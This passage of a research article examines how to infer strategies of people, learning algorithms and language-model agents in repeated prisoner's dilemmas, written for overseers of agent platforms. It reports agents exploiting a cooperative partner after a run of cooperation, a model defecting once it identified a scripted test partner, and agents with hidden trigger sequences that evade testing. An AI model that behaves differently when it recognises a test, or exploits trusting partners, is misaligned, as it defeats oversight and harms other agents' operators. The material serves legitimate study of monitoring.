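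Romero and Rosokha asked 124 participants to specify their strategies directly. Participants first played ten supergames in the ordinary way, with a continuation probability of 0.95. They then used a slider to set their probability of cooperating, from 0% to 100%, in the opening round and after each possible outcome of the previous round. After a practice stage, these rules determined their choices in 40 supergames, and participants could revise the rules halfway through.

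In the final stage, 83 of the 124 participants (67%) used a strategy with some randomness. This supports Breitmoser's side, but nobody specified semi-grim exactly. Even when Romero and Rosokha allowed departures of up to 25 percentage points, only ten participants had strategies that counted as semi-grim. The most common random strategies were closer to TFT, with more cooperation after the player's own one-sided defection than after the partner's. Of the 39 pure strategies, 37 were TFT, GRIM or ALLD, even though the slider made it easy to choose almost anything else.

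Participants were also moving towards these three. When they could revise their rules, 67 of the 84 with random strategies did, compared with 8 of the 38 with pure ones. The randomness fell in 48 changes and rose in 24.

In the 2024 revision of their paper, Backhaus and Breitmoser reply that writing down a strategy differs from playing. A written rule decides hundreds of rounds at once, which spreads the risk, and people may prefer simple rules because the earnings are easier to work out. Romero and Rosokha's own figures are consistent with this objection. When participants chose each move themselves, they cooperated 35% of the time after a round in which only their partner had defected, close to semi-grim's 30%. The rate dropped to 17% when participants first played through written rules and to 12% by the end. Romero and Rosokha suggest that changed incentives, more careful thought and learning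 all contributed, but the experiment can't separate their effects.

The slider could have biased the results the other way, since 99 of its 101 positions produce a random rule. Romero and Rosokha therefore ran further sessions in which participants first chose between a definite and a random rule, and could make the rule depend on up to eight previous rounds. Most strategies still contained some randomness, but some participants replaced random rules with definite ones that used more of the previous rounds. Some of the apparent randomness in the main experiment may therefore have arisen because participants couldn't make their rules depend on enough previous rounds.

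### What the estimates found when the strategies were known

Because Romero and Rosokha had the written strategies, they could compare them with the strategies SFEM estimated from the moves using each candidate list. When the candidates were the 20 pure strategies that Fudenberg and colleagues had used, SFEM correctly identified TFT, GRIM and ALLD as the most common, but it classified many of the random variants of TFT as TFT.

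When the candidates were the six strategies from Breitmoser's 2015 paper, semi-grim was the most common, at an estimated 35%. Some participants whom this estimate would label semi-grim had written almost exactly GRIM, TFT or ALLD. These three strategies differ in the opening round, which the 2015 list ignores, and after one-sided defections, which preceded only about 20% of the moves. Semi-grim's fixed responses fit all three reasonably well in the other 80%, and its one adjustable probability could fit their different responses to one-sided defections.

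Backhaus and Breitmoser's newer model includes the opening round, so the criticism applies less to it. Many people probably randomise somewhat in ordinary play, especially before they have much experience, but we can't yet say that they follow semi-grim in particular. An analyst can avoid part of the dispute by reporting both the strategy label and how often cooperative players forgive a one-sided defection.

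### Learning algorithms that play unlisted strategies

A list built for people can fail much more badly with AI players. In *Algorithmic Cooperation*, Kasberger, Martin and colleagues (2026) studied Q-learning algorithms, which keep a table of estimated long-run payoffs for each action after each recent history. An algorithm usually takes the action with the higher estimate, sometimes tries one at random, and updates the table with the payoff it receives. After training, the table shows the algorithm's strategy, so the true strategy mix is known.

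The payoffs were T = 50, P = 25 and S = 12, with a reward R of 32, 40 or 48 and a continuation probability between 0.5 and 0.95. For each combination, the researchers trained 1,000 pairs of algorithms. They stopped training a pair when neither algorithm had changed its strategy for 100 million rounds, or after a billion rounds in total. In the main version, the algorithms' choices could depend only on the previous round.

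At the highest reward and continuation probability, 64% of the algorithms learned a strategy of cooperating only after mutual defection. Kasberger and colleagues call this strategy win-shift, lose-shift and say nobody had documented it before. When two algorithms both follow it, they alternate between mutual cooperation and mutual defection. Another 10% of the algorithms played WSLS, 6% TFT and 3% ALLD, and none played GRIM. Among people in the same game, SFEM estimated that 44% played TFT or one of its variants and 49% played GRIM or one of its variants.

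This odd cycle probably comes from how the algorithms learn. Two algorithms that always defect keep earning 25, and their estimated payoff from defecting may eventually fall below their estimate for cooperating. If both switch to cooperation at about the same time, they earn R. This reinforces cooperation, but only in rounds that follow mutual defection.

Kasberger and colleagues first ran SFEM with a list of 25 strategies that included win-shift, lose-shift. For algorithms with a one-round memory, the estimated shares were mostly close to the true ones. They then reran it with only the strategies that at least 5% of people had used in the same version of the game. In some versions this also removed ALLC or ALLD. The table gives the true shares of the two strategies that people hardly use, and the tremble rate under each list.

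| Reward and continuation probability | Win-shift, lose-shift | WSLS | Tremble rate, 25 strategies | Tremble rate, human strategies only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32, 0.95 | 2% | 10% | 1% | 3% |
| 40, 0.90 | 7% | 18% | 1% | 7% |
| 40, 0.95 | 9% | 18% | 1% | 8% |
| 48, 0.75 | 38% | 4% | 2% | 20% |
| 48, 0.90 | 56% | 15% | 1% | 31% |
| 48, 0.95 | 64% | 10% | 1% | 35% |

The last row is a real case of the failure in the WSLS example. The third row may be more worrying, because the tremble rate was only 8% even though more than a quarter of the algorithms followed one of the two missing strategies. That rate is lower than the rates Fudenberg and colleagues found for people, so an analyst who saw it would probably have no reason to doubt the list.

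Even the longer list failed when the algorithms could remember three rounds. In the most cooperative versions of the game, the estimated tremble rate rose to 16% or 17%. The trained algorithms never made random mistakes, so all of that must come from strategies not on the list.

The researchers also could not have thought of every candidate in advance. In an earlier version of *Algorithmic Cooperation*, Kasberger, Martin and colleagues (2023) say they added win-shift, lose-shift to the list only after finding it in the algorithms' tables. A list that suits an algorithm under one form of training may not suit it under another. When Kasberger and colleagues trained the algorithms in groups of ten and changed partners after every supergame, win-shift, lose-shift disappeared and GRIM became the main cooperative strategy.

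### Language models and randomness

The 2023 version also had copies of GPT-3.5 play the game. According to SFEM, they mostly played ALLC, TFT, GRIM and WSLS, so they too used a strategy that is rare among people. Their cooperation rate hardly changed with the reward or the continuation probability, unlike that of people or Q-learning algorithms. Pal and colleagues found partly random responses in Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5, so these newer models don't fit the standard list neatly either.

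If some language models seem to respond at random, we might add random strategies to the list. Doing so assumes that each choice is an independent draw with a fixed probability. In *Do Language Models Mix?*, Foster (2026) tested whether six recent models, including GPT-6 Luna, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, can make such draws.

In a simple test, models were told to choose one letter with a stated probability and another letter otherwise. When the probabilities were unequal and the models could reason before answering, they almost always chose the more likely letter. Gemma 4 and Qwen3.8 each did so in all 3,840 replies. A model told to cooperate 30% of the time might therefore never cooperate.

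Showing the models their previous choices produced a different pattern. Foster asked for equal probabilities in sequences of ten decisions, and five of the six models changed letter between 80% and 99% of the time. All 48 of Gemma 4's sequences contained exactly five of each letter, whereas fair coin tosses would split evenly in only about 12 of 48. The model seems to have used its earlier choices to keep the counts equal. If an agent forgave defections in this way, its overall rate of forgiveness might look like semi-grim's, but its next move would depend on how often it had forgiven before.

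Foster also had the models play matching pennies, a game in which one player wants both to choose the same action and the other wants them to differ. A predictable player can be exploited, so both should randomise. When the payoffs gave no reason to prefer either action, Gemma 4, playing the role that wants to match, chose the action listed first in all 1,440 of its replies. Foster had listed each action first in half of the prompts, so the model chose each action exactly 50% of the time. An analyst who pooled these replies would see what looked like random play, although the prompt completely predicted the model's choice. Pooling replies could mislead in the same way when agents' operators word their prompts differently.

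When Foster gave the models a tool that returns random numbers, the average gap between the stated probabilities and the models' actual rates fell from 15–19 percentage points to 3 or less. But in matching pennies, several models often chose not to use the tool. So a semi-grim strategy with independent draws is a more plausible candidate for an agent that has such a tool and is instructed to use it.

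These were one-off choices between letters, not repeated prisoner's dilemmas. When a language model gives different answers to the same question about the dilemma, we can still describe them with a probability, as long as we check whether the choices also depend on earlier choices or on the prompt's wording.

### Ways to repair the list

If the list leaves out strategies that agents use, we can lengthen it, but we can't include every possible strategy. Leaving aside the opening moves, 16 pure strategies look back one round, 65,536 look back two, and about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ look back three. A long list also contains strategies that behave almost identically, which makes the estimates of their separate shares imprecise. It is better to choose additions by studying similar agents whose strategies we can read, as Kasberger and colleagues did with the algorithms' tables.

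We can also include a strategy with free parameters, such as a memory-one strategy whose probabilities the software estimates from the data. Depending on the estimates, it can represent WSLS, semi-grim or win-shift-lose-shift. But the same name can then cover different behaviour. Breitmoser's list includes a generalised GRIM, which always cooperates after mutual cooperation and otherwise cooperates with one adjustable probability. In Romero and Rosokha's data, that probability was estimated at 24%, and the players assigned to the strategy were fairly random, many of them having written variants of TFT. When the researchers removed two other strategies from the list, the estimate fell to 2.5%, and the players assigned to generalised GRIM were now close to GRIM or ALLD. Only two participants were assigned to it both times. The share of such a strategy therefore means little without the estimated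 probabilities.

Romero and Rosokha removed those two strategies because an information criterion favoured the shorter list. Such criteria reward a good fit and penalise extra parameters. The Bayesian information criterion, for example, is

BIC = q ln n − 2 ln L,

where q is the number of free parameters, n the number of observations and L the likelihood. Lower values are better, so adding a strategy with no parameters besides its share is worthwhile only if it raises ln L by more than ½ ln n.

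Suppose 100 agents each play ten rounds against a partner that always defects. One plays WSLS, the other 99 play TFT perfectly, and we fix the tremble rate at 10%. Adding WSLS to a list that lacks it raises ln L by about 3.2. The threshold for keeping it is 2.3 if n is the number of agents and 3.5 if n is the number of decisions, so we keep WSLS in the first case and drop it in the second. Using such a criterion can therefore make us drop a rare strategy that an overseer would want to know about. It also compares only the lists we try, and the best of them may still be poor.

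Held-out play can show that a list is poor. We fit the candidate strategies to part of each agent's record and use them to predict the rest. In the WSLS example, TFT and GRIM correctly predict three of the last five moves. But in the first five rounds, the agent always defected after CD and always cooperated after DD, and assuming that this pattern continues correctly predicts all five remaining moves. When such a simple rule beats every candidate, the list is missing something. The check works only if the held-out rounds include situations where the missing strategy would play differently from the candidates.

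Finally, we can add an explicit "none of these" class, so that an agent that fits none of the listed strategies isn't assigned to one of them. The simplest such class is a coin-flipper. Under it, our ten-round WSLS record has a probability of about 0.001, roughly 18 times its probability under TFT with a tremble rate of 10%. But if the software can raise the tremble rate to 40%, TFT fits slightly better than the coin-flipper, and the agent is again classified as a reciprocator.

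A memory-one strategy with unknown probabilities makes a better catch-all. To penalise its flexibility, we average the likelihood over all possible values of those probabilities instead of choosing the values that fit best. The agent defected all five times after CD, which has an averaged probability of 1/6, and cooperated all four times after DD, which has one of 1/5. The opening move has a probability of 1/2, so the whole record has a probability of 1/60, about 14 times what TFT can achieve even with a 40% tremble rate. An agent that plays TFT perfectly against the same partner would still count as TFT, because TFT with a 10% tremble rate makes its record about 12 times as likely as the catch-all does.

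The catch-all will still miss some strategies with a longer memory, and an overseer can't tell from its share whether the agents in it are harmless or exploitative. Someone would have to look through their logs for a shared pattern, add it to the list as a new candidate, and test it on agents whose logs weren't used to find it.

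## Whether observed play can tell the candidate strategies apart

Even if the candidate list contains every strategy in use, observed play may not reveal what share of agents uses each one. ALLC, TFT, GRIM, WSLS and T2 all cooperate as long as nobody has defected. Economists call strategies observationally equivalent when they prescribe the same actions in every observed history, and no method that uses only moves can separate them. An overseer whose log shows only trades without defections therefore can't tell which agents would retaliate against a newcomer that defects and which would let it exploit them.

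ALLD differs from the other strategies in the opening round. Suppose we watch 100 agents, each with a partner that always cooperates, and 30 of them always defect while 70 always cooperate. SFEM will put ALLD at about 30% wherever its search starts. ALLC, TFT, GRIM and WSLS will share the other 70%, but the records contain no information about how to divide it, because every division fits equally well. The split SFEM reports depends only on where the search starts, even though it looks like an estimate. Starting from equal shares gives 17.5% for each of the four. Starting with ALLC five times as common as each of the others gives about 44% ALLC and 9% for each of the rest.

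(ALLD can be confused with D-TFT, which also opens with a defection. But if the partner opens with cooperation, D-TFT cooperates in round 2 and ALLD doesn't.)

### How much one round can show

A round is informative if at least two candidate strategies prescribe different actions given the history before it. With a tremble rate of 10%, each round on which two strategies disagree shifts the odds between them by a factor of 9, as in the earlier comparison of TFT and ALLC. Two such rounds that favour the same strategy shift the odds by a factor of 81. Rounds on which the strategies agree don't change the odds, however many there are.

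In general, with a tremble rate of γ,

odds afterwards = odds before × ((1 − γ)/γ)ᵃ⁻ᵇ,

where a is the number of informative rounds that fit the first strategy and b the number that fit the second. One informative round can mislead us, because the agent may have trembled in it. With a tremble rate of 10%, choosing the strategy that fits more of the informative rounds gives the wrong answer 10% of the time with one round, 2.8% with three and 0.9% with five.

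When players make fewer mistakes, each informative round is more conclusive, but such rounds are also rarer in a cooperative population. *Win-Stay-Lose-Shift as a self-confirming equilibrium in the iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2021) models an observer who watches a population before joining it. To tell certain strategies apart, the observer has to see how players react after only one of them has defected. If such defections occur only by mistake, at a rate ε, the observer needs far more than 1/ε observations. With one mistake in a thousand moves, a few hundred observations would leave the observer's initial beliefs almost unchanged.

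### People playing GPT-5.2

The experiment by Anwar and Georgalos shows how quickly it becomes hard to tell strategies apart from observed play once players cooperate. The 234 participants were split among four treatments. In three, people knowingly played GPT-5.2, with no chat (54 people), one chat before each supergame (72) or a chat before every round (54). In the fourth, 54 people played one another and chatted before every round. Everyone played seven supergames totalling 30 rounds, and GPT-5.2 started each supergame with no memory of the earlier ones.

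The table gives the estimated strategy shares for the people. Its last row gives the share of rounds that followed a defection in the same supergame, because only those rounds can tell the five cooperative candidates apart.

| | AI, no chat | AI, chat before supergame | AI, chat every round | Human, chat every round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperation rate | 49% | 84% | 85% | 76% |
| ALLD | 40.2% | 2.4% | 5.5% | 5.3% |
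| ALLC | 5.6% | 13.7% | 40.1% | 14.6% |
| TFT | 9.4% | 8.1% | 0.0% | 39.5% |
| GRIM | 40.0% | 55.6% | 12.4% | 28.3% |
| WSLS | 4.8% | 12.0% | 21.2% | 7.7% |
| T2 | 0.0% | 8.2% | 20.7% | 4.6% |
| Tremble rate | 16.5% | 9.0% | 10.0% | 9.2% |
| Rounds after a defection | 46.5% | 15.8% | 16.1% | 28.5% |

When people could chat with the AI, each person's record contained about five rounds after a defection, compared with 14 when they couldn't. Even some of those five rounds don't help tell the strategies apart. For example, if both players keep defecting, TFT and GRIM produce the same move in every round.

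Four shares in the table show the effect on precision, since all are close to 40% and each comes from 54 people. If we knew everyone's strategy, each share would have a standard error of 6.7 percentage points. The reported standard error for ALLD without chat is 6.9, so there was almost no confusion about who always defected. It is 8.3 for GRIM without chat, 9.2 for TFT against a human and 11.9 for ALLC when people chatted with the AI every round. The errors for the cooperative strategies grow as the share of rounds after a defection falls. When people chatted with the AI every round, we can be fairly confident that about 95% of them followed one of the five cooperative strategies, but not about how many followed each one.

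Anwar and Georgalos conclude that people tend to reciprocate with a human partner but cooperate unconditionally with the AI. They warn, however, that histories with little defection limit what can be inferred from the estimates. The estimated share of TFT differs greatly between human and AI partners (95% confidence interval 17 to 62 points), but the interval for the difference in ALLC includes zero (−1 to 52 points).

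The ALLC label also calls for caution because GPT-5.2 almost never defected first. Without chat, cooperation broke down in about 243 supergames, and the AI defected first in only one of them. With chat every round, it broke down in about 120, and the person defected first in 95% of those. So people had nearly always provoked the AI's defections. Someone labelled ALLC may have accepted retaliation that seemed deserved, but might still retaliate if the AI defected without provocation. The experiment provides very little evidence about how people respond to unprovoked defection, which is the case that matters most to an overseer worried about exploitative agents.

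### Did GPT-5.2 change its strategy?

The estimates for GPT-5.2 also differ between treatments.

| | No chat | Chat before supergame | Chat every round |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALLC | 0.0% | 5.0% | 23.3% |
| TFT | 90.3% | 47.3% | 64.2% |
| GRIM | 7.5% | 42.9% | 0.0% |
| WSLS | 0.0% | 0.0% | 12.4% |
| T2 | 2.3% | 4.8% | 0.0% |

ALLD was at zero throughout. Anwar and Georgalos attribute the changes to the histories GPT-5.2 met, rather than to a change in the AI itself, because it opened with cooperation in about 90% or more of supergames in every treatment. The histories surely explain part of the difference, since TFT and GRIM play differently only after a partner defects and then returns to cooperation, which can't happen often when few partners defect. But the opening moves can't show whether the AI's strategy changed, because TFT, GRIM and ALLC all open with cooperation.

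GPT-5.2's chat messages give some reason to think its responses changed too. Anwar and Georgalos classified each speaker's messages in each chat period by the rule stated in them. The next table compares the stated rules with the estimated strategies.

| | GPT-5.2, chat before supergame | GPT-5.2, chat every round | People with AI, chat before supergame | People with people, chat every round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
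| Stated TFT | 51.3% | 51.4% | 3.7% | 0.0% |
| Stated GRIM | 17.2% | 1.6% | 3.5% | 0.0% |
| Conditional rule, details unclear | 28.3% | 26.1% | 6.8% | 0.0% |
| No identifiable rule | 1.8% | 19.6% | 79.1% | 97.0% |
| Estimated TFT | 47.3% | 64.2% | 8.1% | 39.5% |
| Estimated GRIM | 42.9% | 0.0% | 55.6% | 28.3% |

GPT-5.2 announced GRIM about ten times as often when it could chat only before the supergame, and its estimated GRIM share is also high in that condition. It may have committed to permanent punishment more often because it had no later chance to renegotiate. A direct test would give the model identical sequences of moves, with and without the chat, and compare its next actions.

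People's statements are much less useful. Nobody who chatted with another person stated TFT, yet the estimate assigns it to 40% of them. The two results are compatible because most people never stated a rule.

Following a stated rule is also weak evidence when no one has defected yet. After a player announced TFT before a supergame, the first move matched it 95.9% of the time, but ALLC and GRIM also start by cooperating. Threats are a better test. When chat was available every round, players threatened to punish a partner who had just defected in 108 cases, and then defected in only half of them. Anwar and Georgalos describe this as participants failing to carry out their threats. By their counts, however, people made only about 14 of the 558 threats in this treatment, so GPT-5.2 must have made at least 94 of the 108. Some of these messages may have been warnings about the next defection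 rather than the last one. Even so, GPT-5.2 punished almost every defection when it couldn't chat, so the conversation probably affected how it responded, which TFT can't represent because it depends only on moves.

### Agents that defect later

Some agents cooperate at first and defect later without provocation. *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (2026) examines a small reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, in 30-round games against scripted partners. The prompt included the last ten rounds and a statement that the game would probably continue. In one game against a partner that always cooperates (ALLC), the model cooperated for seven rounds and then defected in the remaining 23.

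After round 7, an analyst would have had no reason to distinguish this agent from ALLC, TFT, GRIM or WSLS. The complete record is misleading in the same way as the imaginary betrayal that fooled the Bayesian agent. GRIM and WSLS both match all 30 moves except the first defection, which SFEM would treat as a tremble. It would then classify the agent as a reciprocator, even though the agent exploited a harmless partner for 23 rounds.

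A longer record of cooperation offers some protection against later defection, but only under an assumption about when agents start to defect. If an agent has the same chance h of starting to defect in every round, the probability that it cooperates for n rounds is (1 − h)ⁿ. After 30 cooperative rounds, we can rule out values of h above about 9.5% with 95% confidence, and after 300 rounds, values above about 1%. If the agent instead waits for a large transaction or the last round to defect, a long record of small transactions in the middle of a relationship is almost no help in predicting what it will do.

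### Creating informative rounds

We can introduce defections instead of waiting for them. *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026) did this in a game where each player chooses a number and higher numbers are less cooperative. In round 6, the researchers made an agent's opponent defect by choosing 5.625, and the agent retaliated with 5.0. In round 7, the opponent made a conciliatory choice of 2.5, and the agent returned to the cooperative level of 3.75. Together, the two moves test whether the agent retaliates and whether it forgives. The same agent raised its number to 4.5 in round 9, near the end of the game, so a test that stopped after round 7 would have missed this late defection.

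The scripted partner determines which strategies we can tell apart. *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (2026) paired GPT-5.2 and three other models with TFT, ALLC, ALLD and a random player for ten rounds at a time. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) used 13 scripted partners, including "suspicious TFT", another name for D-TFT. We can work out what five cooperative strategies would do in the first six rounds against some of these partners.

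| Partner | ALLC | TFT | GRIM | WSLS | T2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALLC or TFT | C C C C C C | C C C C C C | C C C C C C | C C C C C C | C C C C C C |
| ALLD | C C C C C C | C D D D D D | C D D D D D | C D C D C D | C D D C D D |
| Suspicious TFT | C C C C C C | C D C D C D | C D D D D D | C D D C D D | C D D C D D |

ALLC and TFT are useless as test partners here, because they never defect first. ALLD can't separate TFT from GRIM, because it never cooperates and both respond by defecting in every round after the first. Suspicious TFT separates those two, but WSLS and T2 behave identically against it. Together, ALLD and suspicious TFT distinguish all five strategies, at least if neither player trembles. With trembles, we would have to repeat the tests.

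Random errors can also create informative rounds without a scripted partner. In the noisy games of Fudenberg and colleagues, the computer reversed one action in eight. If two players both intend to cooperate, the probability that none of their 14 actions in the first seven rounds is reversed is (7/8)¹⁴, or about 15%, so about 85% of such pairs would have seen a defection by round 8. That share falls to 59% with one reversal in 16 actions, and to zero with no errors.

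But adding noise also changes how people play. In the round after their partner's first defection, participants cooperated 63–77% of the time in noisy games where cooperation could be an equilibrium, but only 13–42% of the time in comparable games without noise. Noise therefore helps us identify the strategies agents use in noisy games, but they may use different ones when a defection is certain to be deliberate.

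### How many tests an unknown agent needs

Identifying one of N deterministic strategies takes at least log₂ N observations, because each observed action is C or D and can at best halve the number of remaining candidates. That means at least three observations for five strategies and five for the 32 pure memory-one strategies (counting different opening moves as different strategies). Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Advanced Reasoning of Large Language Models via Black-Box Environment Interaction*, derive this limit and also estimate how many observations specific kinds of opponent require. For an opponent that repeats a fixed sequence of P moves, they estimate P + 1, which covers one full cycle and one more move to confirm it.

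Many strategies that react to their partners can be written as finite-state automata, like the two-state versions of TFT and GRIM in stratEst. For an automaton with S states, Yin and colleagues give a query count proportional to S times the number of possible moves, which looks too optimistic. *Canonical Algebraic Generators in Automata Learning* (2023) reports Dana Angluin's proof that a learner who can only try inputs and observe the results may need a number of tests that grows exponentially with the number of states, even if that number is known.

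Suppose an agent cooperates unless its partner's first nine moves form one particular sequence, after which it defects forever. The agent needs only 11 states, but in the worst case we have to try all 2⁹ = 512 possible sequences to find the one that triggers defection. If the sequence is 19 moves long, the agent needs 21 states and we might need 524,288 tests.

The number is much smaller if someone can tell us whether a proposed strategy is exactly right and, if it isn't, supply a history on which it fails. *A New Approach for Active Automata Learning Based on Apartness* (2021) presents an algorithm, L#, that then needs at most n − 1 such checks and a number of tests proportional to

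kn² + n log m,

where n is the number of states, k the number of moves the tester can choose from and m the length of the longest failing history. This matches the best known methods. For the 21-state agent, kn² is only 882. But the counterexamples do much of the work, because they reveal the secret sequence. An overseer can't ask for one when the operator won't disclose the program, and usually has to approximate the check with more tests.

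We also need repeated observations of agents that randomise. Yin and colleagues' bound grows with 1/ε², where ε is the error we allow, so halving the error takes four times as many observations. To estimate an agent's chance of forgiving a defection to within 10 percentage points, with 95% confidence, we need to observe its response to up to 96 defections. To estimate it to within five points, we need up to 384.

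These learning methods also assume that every test can start from the same initial state. This is realistic if each session starts a fresh copy of the agent, as it did with GPT-5.2. Some agents can be returned to a known state through play. *On the Power of Deception in Repeated Games* (2026) considers opponents that respond only to how often each action occurred in the last m rounds. Repeating one action m times would erase anything older from such an opponent's memory. No sequence of moves resets a GRIM agent. If an agent keeps records of its partners, the tester may need a new identity for every test.

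### What probing costs

In Anwar and Georgalos's game, a cooperating GRIM agent immediately loses 30 points when its opponent defects. If both players then defect for the rest of the supergame, each earns 13 points less per round than under mutual cooperation. On a real platform, those losses fall on operators who may not have agreed to a test. Probes can also change the mix they are meant to measure. Operators who see their cooperative agents lose money to scripted defectors may replace those agents with less forgiving ones, and a reputation system could spread the effect to agents that were never probed.

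The other problem is that an agent may recognise the scripted partner. *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* repeatedly interrupted a model's reasoning and asked it to identify its partner from a list of types. Against ALLC, the model's probability of defecting rose sharply soon after it became confident that the partner always cooperated. Its final view of the partner typically settled 29% of the way through its reasoning for ALLD and 40% for ALLC, compared with 82% for GRIM and 88% for TFT. The simplest test partners may therefore be the easiest to recognise. The study used one small model, and identifying a partner's strategy isn't the same as realising that the interaction is a test. But the result shows that a scripted partner can elicit behaviour that the agent wouldn't show towards partners that are harder to identify.

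Testers can make probes less conspicuous. *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games* (2021) reanalyses an experiment in which people played 60 rounds against a computer without being told what kind of opponent they had. *Melting Pot 2.0* (2022), a set of tests for learning agents, includes a TFT partner that occasionally defects. This partner usually behaves like an ordinary reciprocator, and its defections look like mistakes. It is probably a better choice for a platform than ALLD, although the test takes longer because the partner rarely defects.

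## Whether an agent's strategy is stable and separate from other agents'

Suppose an overseer has tested 200 agents and identified every strategy correctly. To predict how the population will behave next month, the overseer must also assume that each agent will keep its strategy and that each tested agent provides independent evidence about the untested agents. SFEM makes the same two assumptions when it multiplies likelihoods across an agent's supergames and then across agents.

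### What counts as a change of strategy

An agent can change its behaviour without changing its strategy, because a strategy specifies a move for every possible history. If a partner cooperates for five rounds and then defects for five, a TFT agent plays C C C C C C D D D D. Someone who saw only the last four moves might call the agent ALLD, but it followed the same rule throughout.

*Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (Singh, Radhakrishna and Gulwani, 2025) tested how language models respond when an opponent changes. The opponents were programs from a library of 240 strategies, and in some games the researchers swapped one program for another midway. The AI players took 3.7 rounds on average to recover from the switch, and human players took 5.4. The comparison with people is unreliable, because only ten took part and the paper contradicts itself. Its introduction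 describes the AI players as slower to adapt than people. It also describes people as more cooperative after the switch, although the reported cooperation rates are 62% for people and 67% for the AI players. A fast reaction is not evidence of an unstable strategy, since TFT is a fixed strategy and reacts after a single round.

A better way to test stability is to keep the game the same and change something that shouldn't matter, such as the names of the actions. Changing the payoffs tests something different, because an agent with a consistent aim, such as earning as much as possible, may need a new strategy for a new game.

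### Renaming the actions and changing the payoffs

Georgousis, Lymperaiou and colleagues (2026) ran both tests in *Evaluating Counterfactual Strategic Reasoning in Large Language Models*. Several Claude Sonnet models, DeepSeek R1, Llama 3.3 70B and Mistral Large played a 16-round prisoner's dilemma against copies of themselves and against simple programs. In one variant, the researchers kept the payoffs but renamed the actions "stag" and "hare", after another game, the stag hunt. In a second variant, they used the stag hunt's payoffs, which make cooperation an agent's best choice if its partner also cooperates.

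Most of the stronger models played much the same way after the renaming, but Mistral Large became less consistent and took longer to adapt to its opponents. Its play also varied with the prompt's style. Against a program that always defects, the best possible score was 32 points. Mistral Large averaged 18.6 when the prompt asked it to combine the views of several imaginary experts and 29.8 when asked to reason step by step.

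With the stag hunt's payoffs, many models moved towards cooperation, though some only late in the game. Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek R1 remained cautious. They had also been the least cooperative in the original game, where the others usually earned the full 64 points for 16 rounds of mutual cooperation. So a model can have a recognisable tendency that carries over from one game to another, even if it lowers the model's score. Each combination had at most five runs, and all the models are now several generations old.

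### Five models that hardly respond to risk

*Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence for stable tendencies, from 3,950 games with newer models. Each of six players starts with 40 units and contributes 0, 2 or 4 units to a shared pool in each of ten rounds. If the pool reaches 120 units, everyone keeps what they didn't contribute; otherwise, they all lose it with probability p.

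If the players split the target equally, each contributes 20 units and keeps 20. If nobody contributes, each player keeps 40 units with probability 1 − p, or 40(1 − p) on average. The group should therefore contribute nothing when p is below 0.5 and contribute exactly the target when p is above 0.5. In an earlier experiment with the same rules, groups of people reached the target in half of their games when p was 0.9 and in none when p was 0.1.

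Four of the five AI models contributed roughly 20 units at every positive level of risk. Four also contributed when the risk was zero and contributing protected nothing. Three of the models could usually identify which choice paid more at a given risk, but they contributed the same amount anyway.

The table shows the average contribution per player when all six ran on the same model, with games at p = 0.1 and p = 0.9 combined.

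| Prompt | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | GPT-5.6 Luna | Qwen3-235B | Grok 4.20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 20.9 | 20.0 | 19.9 | 18.4 | 35.1 |
| First rewording | 21.3 | 20.0 | 19.9 | 19.4 | 31.8 |
| Second rewording | 20.9 | 20.0 | 19.8 | 18.0 | 20.6 |
| No hint of an equal split | 21.7 | 20.0 | 19.9 | 34.7 | 40.0 |
| Neutral wording | 21.0 | 20.0 | 19.4 | 18.7 | 39.7 |
| Neutral wording, only own payoff matters | 20.0 | 20.1 | 13.9 | 8.2 | 37.7 |

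The first three columns are stable until the last row, where the prompt states a selfish goal. GPT-5.6 Luna then began to respond to risk, contributing 7.7 units at p = 0.1 and 20.1 at p = 0.9. The same sentence cut Claude's contribution at zero risk from 18.0 to 0.3. Pal and colleagues found a similar effect in the prisoner's dilemma, where three models switched to defecting when told to maximise points. These tendencies seem more stable under changes of wording than under changes of the goal, which operators choose.

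An agent's average contribution may be stable across prompts even when its rule is not. Qwen3-235B usually contributed 2 units in each of the first nine rounds and nothing in the tenth, so its average total was close to 18. Its groups almost always missed the target by the amount withheld in that last round. How often it withheld the last contribution varied widely between prompts, although its average totals for the original prompt and the two rewordings differed by only 1.4 units.

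The models also responded to their partners. When Huynh and colleagues grouped one model with five programs that contributed fixed amounts, the type of partner explained between 69% and 92% of the variation in contributions for every model except Grok. Risk and its interaction with partner type together explained at most 5%. If deployed agents behave like this, an estimate from low-stakes transactions might hold for larger ones. But in an earlier prisoner's dilemma study by some of the same researchers, the share of ALLD fell as the stakes rose, so an overseer should test whether stakes matter in the game at hand.

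### How a few agents can change the rest

A new agent can change a group's results without changing the other agents' strategies. When Huynh and colleagues replaced one of six Gemini players with Qwen3-235B, the group, which had never missed the target before, reached it in only 11 of 30 games. The Gemini players almost always made their last payment, but Qwen usually didn't.

An agent can also persuade others to act differently. In *You Only Align Once*, Hsing, Zheng and colleagues (2026) studied a prisoner's dilemma between two teams of five agents, in which each team discusses its move and then decides by majority vote. They trained a Qwen3-14B "seed" agent on arguments for cooperation written by a larger model. A team of five untrained Qwen3-14B agents cooperated in 24.8% of rounds. With one seed the rate was 62.2%, and with four it was 95.6%. A single Qwen seed also raised cooperation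 in teams of Llama agents from about 65% to 92%.

If we had classified the untrained agents in teams without a seed, we would have underestimated how often they cooperate in teams with one. Their vote depends on what their teammates say, and a strategy based only on moves doesn't account for this.

Hsing and colleagues attribute the effect to persuasion, because a single silenced seed, which could announce its vote but not argue for it, raised cooperation to only 38%. But teams with three or four silenced seeds cooperated in only 50% of rounds, even though the seeds held a majority. Either the silenced seeds often voted to defect, or the figure includes opposing teams without seeds. In both cases, the test is weaker evidence about persuasion than it seems.

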